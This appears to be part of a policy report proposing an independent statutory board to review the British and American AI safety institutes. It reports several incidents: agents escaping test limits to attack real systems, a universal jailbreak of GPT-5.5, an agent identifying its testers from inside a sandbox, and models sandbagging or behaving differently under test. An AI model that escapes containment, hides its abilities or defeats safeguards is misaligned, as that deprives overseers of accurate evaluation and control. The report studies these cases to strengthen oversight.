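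| Appointment | A panel shortlists three people, the minister picks one and a parliamentary committee approves | Australia's energy regulator for the panel, the OBR for approval; the combination is judgement |
| Terms | One seven-year term each, with one seat changing every year | New Zealand's auditor-general; the European Court of Auditors for staggering |
| Vacancies | Members stay for up to 12 months after their terms; the panel's first choice goes to the committee if the minister has not chosen within 90 days | The Federal Trade Commission for staying on; the rest is judgement |
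| Removal | Only for serious misconduct, incapacity or a hidden conflict, with the committee's consent | Australia's authority for listed causes, the OBR for consent |
| Quorum | A majority of the members without a conflict, and at least three; staff may finish and publish reviews that members have approved | NIST's visiting committee for the majority; the rest is judgement |
| Conflicts | No current ties to developers; a 12-month wait before joining; three years without judging a former employer; a paid 12-month wait after leaving | Portugal's water regulator for payment; the periods are judgement |
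| Access | Everything the institute holds except cabinet discussions, within 14 days, plus direct searches of its systems | Canada's review agency; the deadline and searches are judgement |
| Reviews | A full review every two years, on subjects the board chooses and any the minister adds | Australia's original cycle; Canada for the choice of subjects |
| Publication | 21 days for the institute to correct facts; an unclassified version no more than 30 days after the full report | Australia for comments on drafts; the periods are judgement |
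| Replies | 60 days, or 10 working days for an urgent danger | The nuclear committee's 90-day rule; the shorter periods are judgement |
| Interference | Notice to the legislature within five working days | The declassification board's yearly summary; the speed is judgement |
| Money and staff | A separate five-year budget and about ten staff, whom the board hires | British and French energy regulators for multi-year budgets; the amounts are judgement |

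If Parliament can adopt only some of these rules, it should start with access, automatic filling of vacancies and publication without the minister's permission. A board that lacked any one of these could become useless even while the law that created it stayed in force. A shorter deadline for replies would be helpful but not essential.

### Adapting the design to Britain and the United States

Britain's Parliament could pass the whole design, but a later majority could repeal it as easily. The government's party also usually has a majority on Commons committees, which makes committee approval a weaker check. The Public Accounts Committee, whose chair comes from the opposition, might be a better choice than a committee that oversees a single department. It would also keep the role if a prime minister moved AISI to another department again. A separate commission of MPs already examines the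 National Audit Office's budget request and could do the same for the board. Publishing the board's reports under Parliament's authority would protect it from libel claims by developers.

An American board would have to appoint and remove its members differently. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot give one of its houses a veto over executive decisions, and the same reasoning rules out a committee's veto over who joins or leaves an executive board. A rule that filled seats automatically could also conflict with the Constitution's requirements for appointing executive officers. After the 2026 ruling on presidential removals, it is uncertain whether members of an executive board would keep their protection from dismissal.

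Congress could avoid most of these problems by putting the board in the legislative branch. The comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, could choose the members from a list drawn up by the National Academies. The president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, who already appoints the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Five members serving five-year terms would be enough, and borrowing specialists from the accountability office would keep the cost down. The board would report to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and the commerce secretary would have the same 60 days to reply.

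The board would have to remain limited to investigating, and an administration could still resist it by withholding files or refusing clearances. Congress could respond by holding hearings or attaching conditions to the Commerce Department's funding, but only if enough members wanted the information the board had sought.

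## Whether a board could judge an institute's performance and independence

A board with access to all of an institute's files could check most of what the institute had done. Judging how well its tests worked would be harder, because an institute may test only 15 or so models a year and a missed danger can go unnoticed for a long time. Interference is easier to establish, because a single email asking testers to soften a finding can be enough.

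### Evidence about performance

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of major models that the institute tests before release. The board would have to decide which models count as major before seeing which ones the institute had tested. If the institute drew up the list afterwards, it could leave off the models it had missed. The board could count, for example, the strongest new model from each leading developer, plus any model that reaches its developer's own threshold for dangerous capability.

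A list of releases would still leave out models that companies use only internally. OpenAI said that an internal research model was mainly responsible when the company's agents escaped their test limits in the summer of 2026. A board should therefore report separately on whether the institute has tested any such models.

For each test, the board would record when the testers first had a working model, when they told the developer about each serious problem, and when the developer released the model. Even a month of testing leaves the developer no time for repairs if it ends the night before the launch. Comparing tests by length alone can mislead, because one ten-day test might allow the model ten times as much computing power as another.

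Depth of access covers what the testers could do with the model, such as switching off its safeguards, reading its reasoning or testing the exact version the public would get. Access can be deep in one respect and shallow in another. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request AISI tried from OpenAI's list. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked.

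That case also shows how a board could measure whether anyone acts on findings. The board would record that OpenAI had responded and that nobody at AISI had confirmed the repair, then ask whether AISI got another chance to check. It would also check dates, because the institute deserves less credit for a fix if the developer's engineers were already working on it when the institute reported the flaw. To see whether a serious finding changed a minister's decision, the board could follow it through briefings and meetings.

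Outsiders should also be able to reproduce at least some results. AISI has published Inspect, its testing software, so other laboratories can use the same tools and run them on open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI found in July 2026 that these models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Another laboratory could check at least the open models' scores. For an unreleased model, the board would have to find a second team with security clearance and the developer's consent.

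The second team should check the transcripts as well as the scores. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, AI researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

A fair, strict definition of a miss would be a dangerous ability or behaviour that the institute tested for and did not find, but that somebody later found in the same version of the model under similar conditions. This would exclude dangers outside the institute's remit and those that appeared only after the developer changed the model. The board should publish the definition in advance, because both the institute and its critics will have reasons to argue about it once a miss comes to light.

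### Evidence about independence

The board could compare each report's drafts with the published version and ask who requested each change. Most changes will be innocent. A developer may correct an error or ask the institute to remove instructions that would help an attacker. The board should look for a pattern, such as findings repeatedly becoming milder after one company's comments, without new evidence. To spot delays, it could compare when the testers finished each report with when it was published.

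A budget cut after an unwelcome finding is suspicious but proves little by itself, since the government may have cut every unit in the department that year. The board would need to compare the institute's budget with those of similar units and read the papers in which officials proposed the cut.

Staff moves are also hard to interpret, because developers employ many of the people an institute needs. The board could count the testers who came from developers or left for them, and check how recently those who left had tested their new employer's models. A tester who leaves for Google after two years of work on biology is probably of little concern, but one who was negotiating a job with Google while deciding how to describe a fault in its model is a serious problem, even if the description was fair.

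The board should read the institute's agreements with developers to see whether a company can block publication, forbid certain tests or withdraw its model at any time. It could then check whether access worsened after critical reports. However, testers who fear losing access may leave out a criticism before anyone asks them to, so there would be no edited draft to find. The board could discover this only by asking staff in confidence what they had chosen to leave out.

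### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose developers release 20 major models in two years and an institute tests 12 of them before release. Its coverage is 60 percent. At the end of the two years, nobody knows of a danger that the tests missed.

The institute's observed miss rate over 12 tests is zero, but its true rate could be much higher. Suppose every test has the same chance, *m*, of missing something, and one test's result does not affect another's. The chance of 12 tests without a miss is then (1 − *m*)^12. This chance is below 5 percent if *m* is above 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22 percent, which is therefore the 95 percent upper bound on the true miss rate. An institute that missed something in one test out of five would still have about a 7 percent chance of a perfect record over 12 tests.

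Suppose two misses emerge. The observed rate becomes 2 out of 12, or 17 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval, which is calculated from the probability of each possible number of misses, runs from about 2 percent to 48 percent. The result is therefore consistent both with an institute that almost never misses anything and with one whose tests miss something nearly half the time.

If the institute tested 12 more models over the next two years without a miss, the board still couldn't be sure that the tests had improved, though the director would probably say they had. If the miss rate had stayed at one in six, there would be about an 11 percent chance of no misses in 12 tests. The institute would need 59 tests without a miss to get the upper bound on the miss rate below 5 percent. At six tests a year that would take almost ten years, and by then the models and methods would have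 changed many times.

These calculations favor the institute because they count every test as a chance to miss a dangerous ability, even though the institute can't miss one in a model that has none. If only three of the 12 models had a dangerous ability, and the institute found it in all three, the upper bound on the share of dangerous models it misses would be about 63 percent. The board would not know how many of the models were dangerous, so it could not be sure which calculation to use.

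The tests are also unlikely to be independent of one another. The same people may run all 12 with the same software and the same limit on computing power, so one bad decision could spoil them all. For example, Anthropic's models broke into real systems in four cases during outside tests. According to Anthropic, one evaluation partner had built every test involved, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The four cases are therefore not separate pieces of evidence about how often such tests go wrong.

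The miss rate also excludes the eight models the institute did not test, which may have been the most dangerous if their developers had something to hide. A board should still publish these figures with their intervals, because a fall in coverage from 60 to 20 percent would matter. But it would learn more about effectiveness by examining a few tests in detail.

### The British institute's public record

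AISI tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. In October 2025 Narayan told Parliament that the total had passed 30, including tests before and after release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a similar figure in December, as did ministers the following April. Either AISI tested few new models that winter or officials kept using an old number. None of these statements included the number of major models developers had released, so nobody could use them to calculate what share AISI had tested.

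After Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to Gemini 3, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied in January 2026 that the government would not give a "running commentary", because of commercial and security sensitivities.

The government has been more open when the news was good. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. In August, Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that when asked about Mythos 5.1 in September,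 the Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra. A board could end this selective disclosure by publishing a complete list of models offered, refused and tested, perhaps after a three-month delay to protect companies' plans.

AISI's coverage around that September depends heavily on which models a board counts. AISI tested Astra and did not get Mythos 5.1. ITPro, citing Politico, named three more models that the White House had reportedly asked developers to withhold: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If AISI got none of those three before release, it covered one of the five models, or 20 percent. If a board counted only Astra and Mythos 5.1, whose status AISI's director had confirmed, coverage was 50 percent.

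Access improved in October, when Narayan said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

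AISI can work quickly. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and security experts cited them widely. But it has run far more tests than it has published results for. The summaries on AISI's blog name the models in only one evaluation from 2025, of three versions of Anthropic's Claude. The 2026 summaries name more, including Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra.

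The best public evidence of a weakness is AISI's own *Incident Report* (2026) on the test in which agents attacked real targets. The report dates the agents' behaviour to between 25 and 28 July. AISI discovered it on the morning of the 28th, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for about three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity network. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

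AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The test's controls failed, but AISI may also have missed signs of this behaviour earlier. It had been able to use Mythos 5 since its launch, according to ITPro, and said it had not anticipated how severe the behaviour would be. A board would want to know whether any earlier test of the model should have revealed the same tendency.

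There is no public evidence that a minister or developer has changed an AISI finding, or that the government has cut AISI's budget after an unwelcome one. AISI's willingness to publish its own mistakes also counts in favour of its independence. Its independence is weakest on access to models and computing power. According to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026), Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent. A developer or a foreign government might therefore be able to restrict the computers AISI needs as well as the models.

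### The American institute's public record

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but some may have covered the same model, so the total does not show that CAISI tested more models than AISI. CAISI had agreements with five developers by then, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Nobody has published the share of those developers' releases that CAISI tested.

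The order to stop publishing assessments is the clearest public example of outside control over either institute's findings. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop while the administration carried out a new executive order. The pause was meant to be temporary, but CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to Associated Press.

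The order shows who controlled publication, but not why they used it that way. Cairncross wanted security to play a bigger part in testing, and a government can have good reasons to keep a model's hacking abilities secret. A board could read the unpublished assessments and see whether they contained dangerous details, or findings that would have embarrassed a company or an official.

One joint result did appear after the order. In July, AISI's blog published both institutes' assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed the leading American models on cyber capability. Officials may have approved this because it made American companies look good, or AISI may have been free to publish work it shared. One case is not enough to tell which, but a board could check whether CAISI had finished similar assessments of American models and kept the results secret.

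CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. Chris Fall, who took over after the White House removed Collin Burns, left after about three months, and NIST's director became acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Simply counting staff moves could mislead a board. Hiring Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, might suggest capture, but his removal, which the Washington Post linked to his work at Anthropic, might suggest political interference.

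Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. By then the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The institute's budget has stayed at $10 million, so there is no sign that anyone cut it to punish a finding.

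OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI's role and give it more resources. The company may value the institute's expertise, or prefer a civilian tester to security officials who might delay a release. Its support would give a board good reason to compare how CAISI treated OpenAI's models with how it treated other developers' models, although that support does not show that CAISI is lenient.

The table compares what the public knows about the two institutes with what a board would need.

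| Evidence | What is public | What a board would need |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Rough totals and a few named models | Every model offered, refused and tested, with dates |
| Time and depth | Details of a few tests | Days, computing power, model version and permissions for each test |
| Misses | AISI's account of the July 2026 incident | Later discoveries compared with the original test records |
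| Action on findings | A few examples, such as OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5 | Developers' and ministers' replies, and tests of the repaired models |
| Changed or delayed reports | The order to CAISI and press accounts of it | Drafts, unpublished assessments and requests for changes |
| Staff moves | Changes of director and some senior appointments | Testers' moves and the models they had worked on |
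| Access conditions | Ministers' and companies' descriptions of voluntary agreements | The full terms, and any later changes or threats to withdraw |

The American administration has also declined to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Organisations on the left and right have asked for its release. Without it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether changes in testing follow official policy or are improvised.

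### Prevented harm is invisible

If an institute finds a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, the developer blocks it, and no attack follows, a board might not be able to tell whether the finding prevented an attack or nobody would have tried. Comparing tested models with untested ones would not solve this, because developers may choose to submit the models they have already made safest.

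A board can reasonably count the dangerous weaknesses that the institute found and the developer fixed, as confirmed by later tests. This count shows whether the institute's work made a model harder to misuse, though it does not measure lives saved.

The absence of harm can also make an institute's performance look better than it was. Nobody has found real-world damage from the July 2026 incident, so a board that counted only damage would record none. But AISI reported that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. AISI was lucky that one maintainer refused to accept malicious code, and a board should treat the incident almost as seriously as if the code had gone through.

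### Models that behave differently under test

A model that recognises a test may hide a dangerous ability or behave unusually well. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this changes what oversight can achieve. When a company keeps a simple program secret, forcing it to disclose the program lets reviewers see how it works. Rost argues that with the most advanced models, even full access to the weights and training records does not solve the problem. The paper is based on one analyst's ratings of six arrangements for governing AI, and Rost presents its broader patterns as hypotheses.

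AISI's own work supports the concern. In an experiment it described in April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A model that can do this could also work out that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

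If a model fooled the institute, a board that only read the institute's records would be fooled too. Blind re-testing would help. A second team would test the model without knowing the first team's results, so that it did not unconsciously look for the same answer. It would use different computers and tasks, disguised as ordinary work where possible, to give the model fewer clues that it was being tested. If the teams got very different results, the board would know that at least one test was unreliable.

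The board could also test the institute by having specialists train some models to hide an ability, mix them with ordinary models, and ask the institute to identify which ones were hiding it. AISI has used a similar exercise, called an auditing game, to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms.

Planted models would also ease the shortage of cases, because the board would know how many models were dangerous and could produce more. If the testers caught 30 out of 30 independently prepared models, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 10 percent, and the board would not have to wait years to learn this. The bound would apply only to models of that kind, because a model that specialists have trained to hide an ability might be easier to catch than one that learned to hide it by itself.

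AISI has warned that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A small board could probably afford only a few re-tests each year. It should choose some at random and use the rest to check results where a mistake would do the most damage.

### Targets that the institute could game

An institute that knows how a board will measure it may work to raise its score. If the board rewards coverage, the institute could test every model for only two days and never test one thoroughly. If the board counts how many flaws get fixed, testers could report many trivial ones that developers can fix in an afternoon.

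An institute could easily fake a low miss rate by declaring every model dangerous, but its warnings would soon be useless. The board must therefore count false alarms as well as misses. An institute could also make its conclusions so vague that no later discovery could contradict them. To prevent this, the board could ask testers to record a specific prediction before release, such as the probability that an outsider will break the model's cyber safeguards within six months.

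An institute would find it harder to game several measures than one, since two-day tests would improve its coverage but count against it on time and depth. The board should also choose which tests to examine only after the institute has finished them. Ministers should not tie the institute's budget or its director's pay to any single figure, because that would give staff a strong reason to manipulate it.

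### False assurance from a weak review

A weak review could do more harm than no review. Without one, a minister or regulator at least knows that nobody has checked the institute's tests. But a board might confirm that testers filled in the right forms, fail to notice that they gave models too little computing power, and call the institute effective. A regulator who trusted both the test and the review might then allow a dangerous model onto the market.

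Even a careful review can have this effect once politicians summarise it, as when the Australian government dropped the word "generally" from the 2022 finding on ASIC. Developers would also be tempted to advertise that their models had passed tests by an institute with a good review.

Under Rost's definition, accountability requires a body that can see what an organisation does, make it justify its conduct and impose consequences for poor work. Even a good review board could do only the first two. If ministers ignored its criticism, the institute might keep using a bad test and look more respectable for having been reviewed.

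The board could reduce this danger by stating which tests it examined, what it could not see and how confident it was in each finding, instead of giving an overall grade. "We could not determine whether the biology tests would detect a model that hid its abilities" is less reassuring than "effective", but a regulator could use it to decide how much caution to apply. The law should expressly allow the board to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

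The other safeguard is to review cases in depth after something goes wrong. The board would reconstruct what the institute had tested, what its staff knew and which warning signs they missed, then look for the same fault elsewhere. It should also check whether its own last review had examined the relevant tests and found nothing wrong, and if so, it would have to explain why.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how the second part can work. An automated scan checked a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again, which suggests that it could detect that kind of behaviour. It found no others as serious. However, Anthropic used its own model to look for misconduct by its own models. An outside board could use a different company's model and human readers to repeat the search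 on a sample.

After the July incident, AISI began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. It also planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and in August the two were still working out what the review would cover. METR has the technical knowledge for the job, but AISI invited it and has a say in the review's scope. A statutory board could set the scope itself and hire METR to help.
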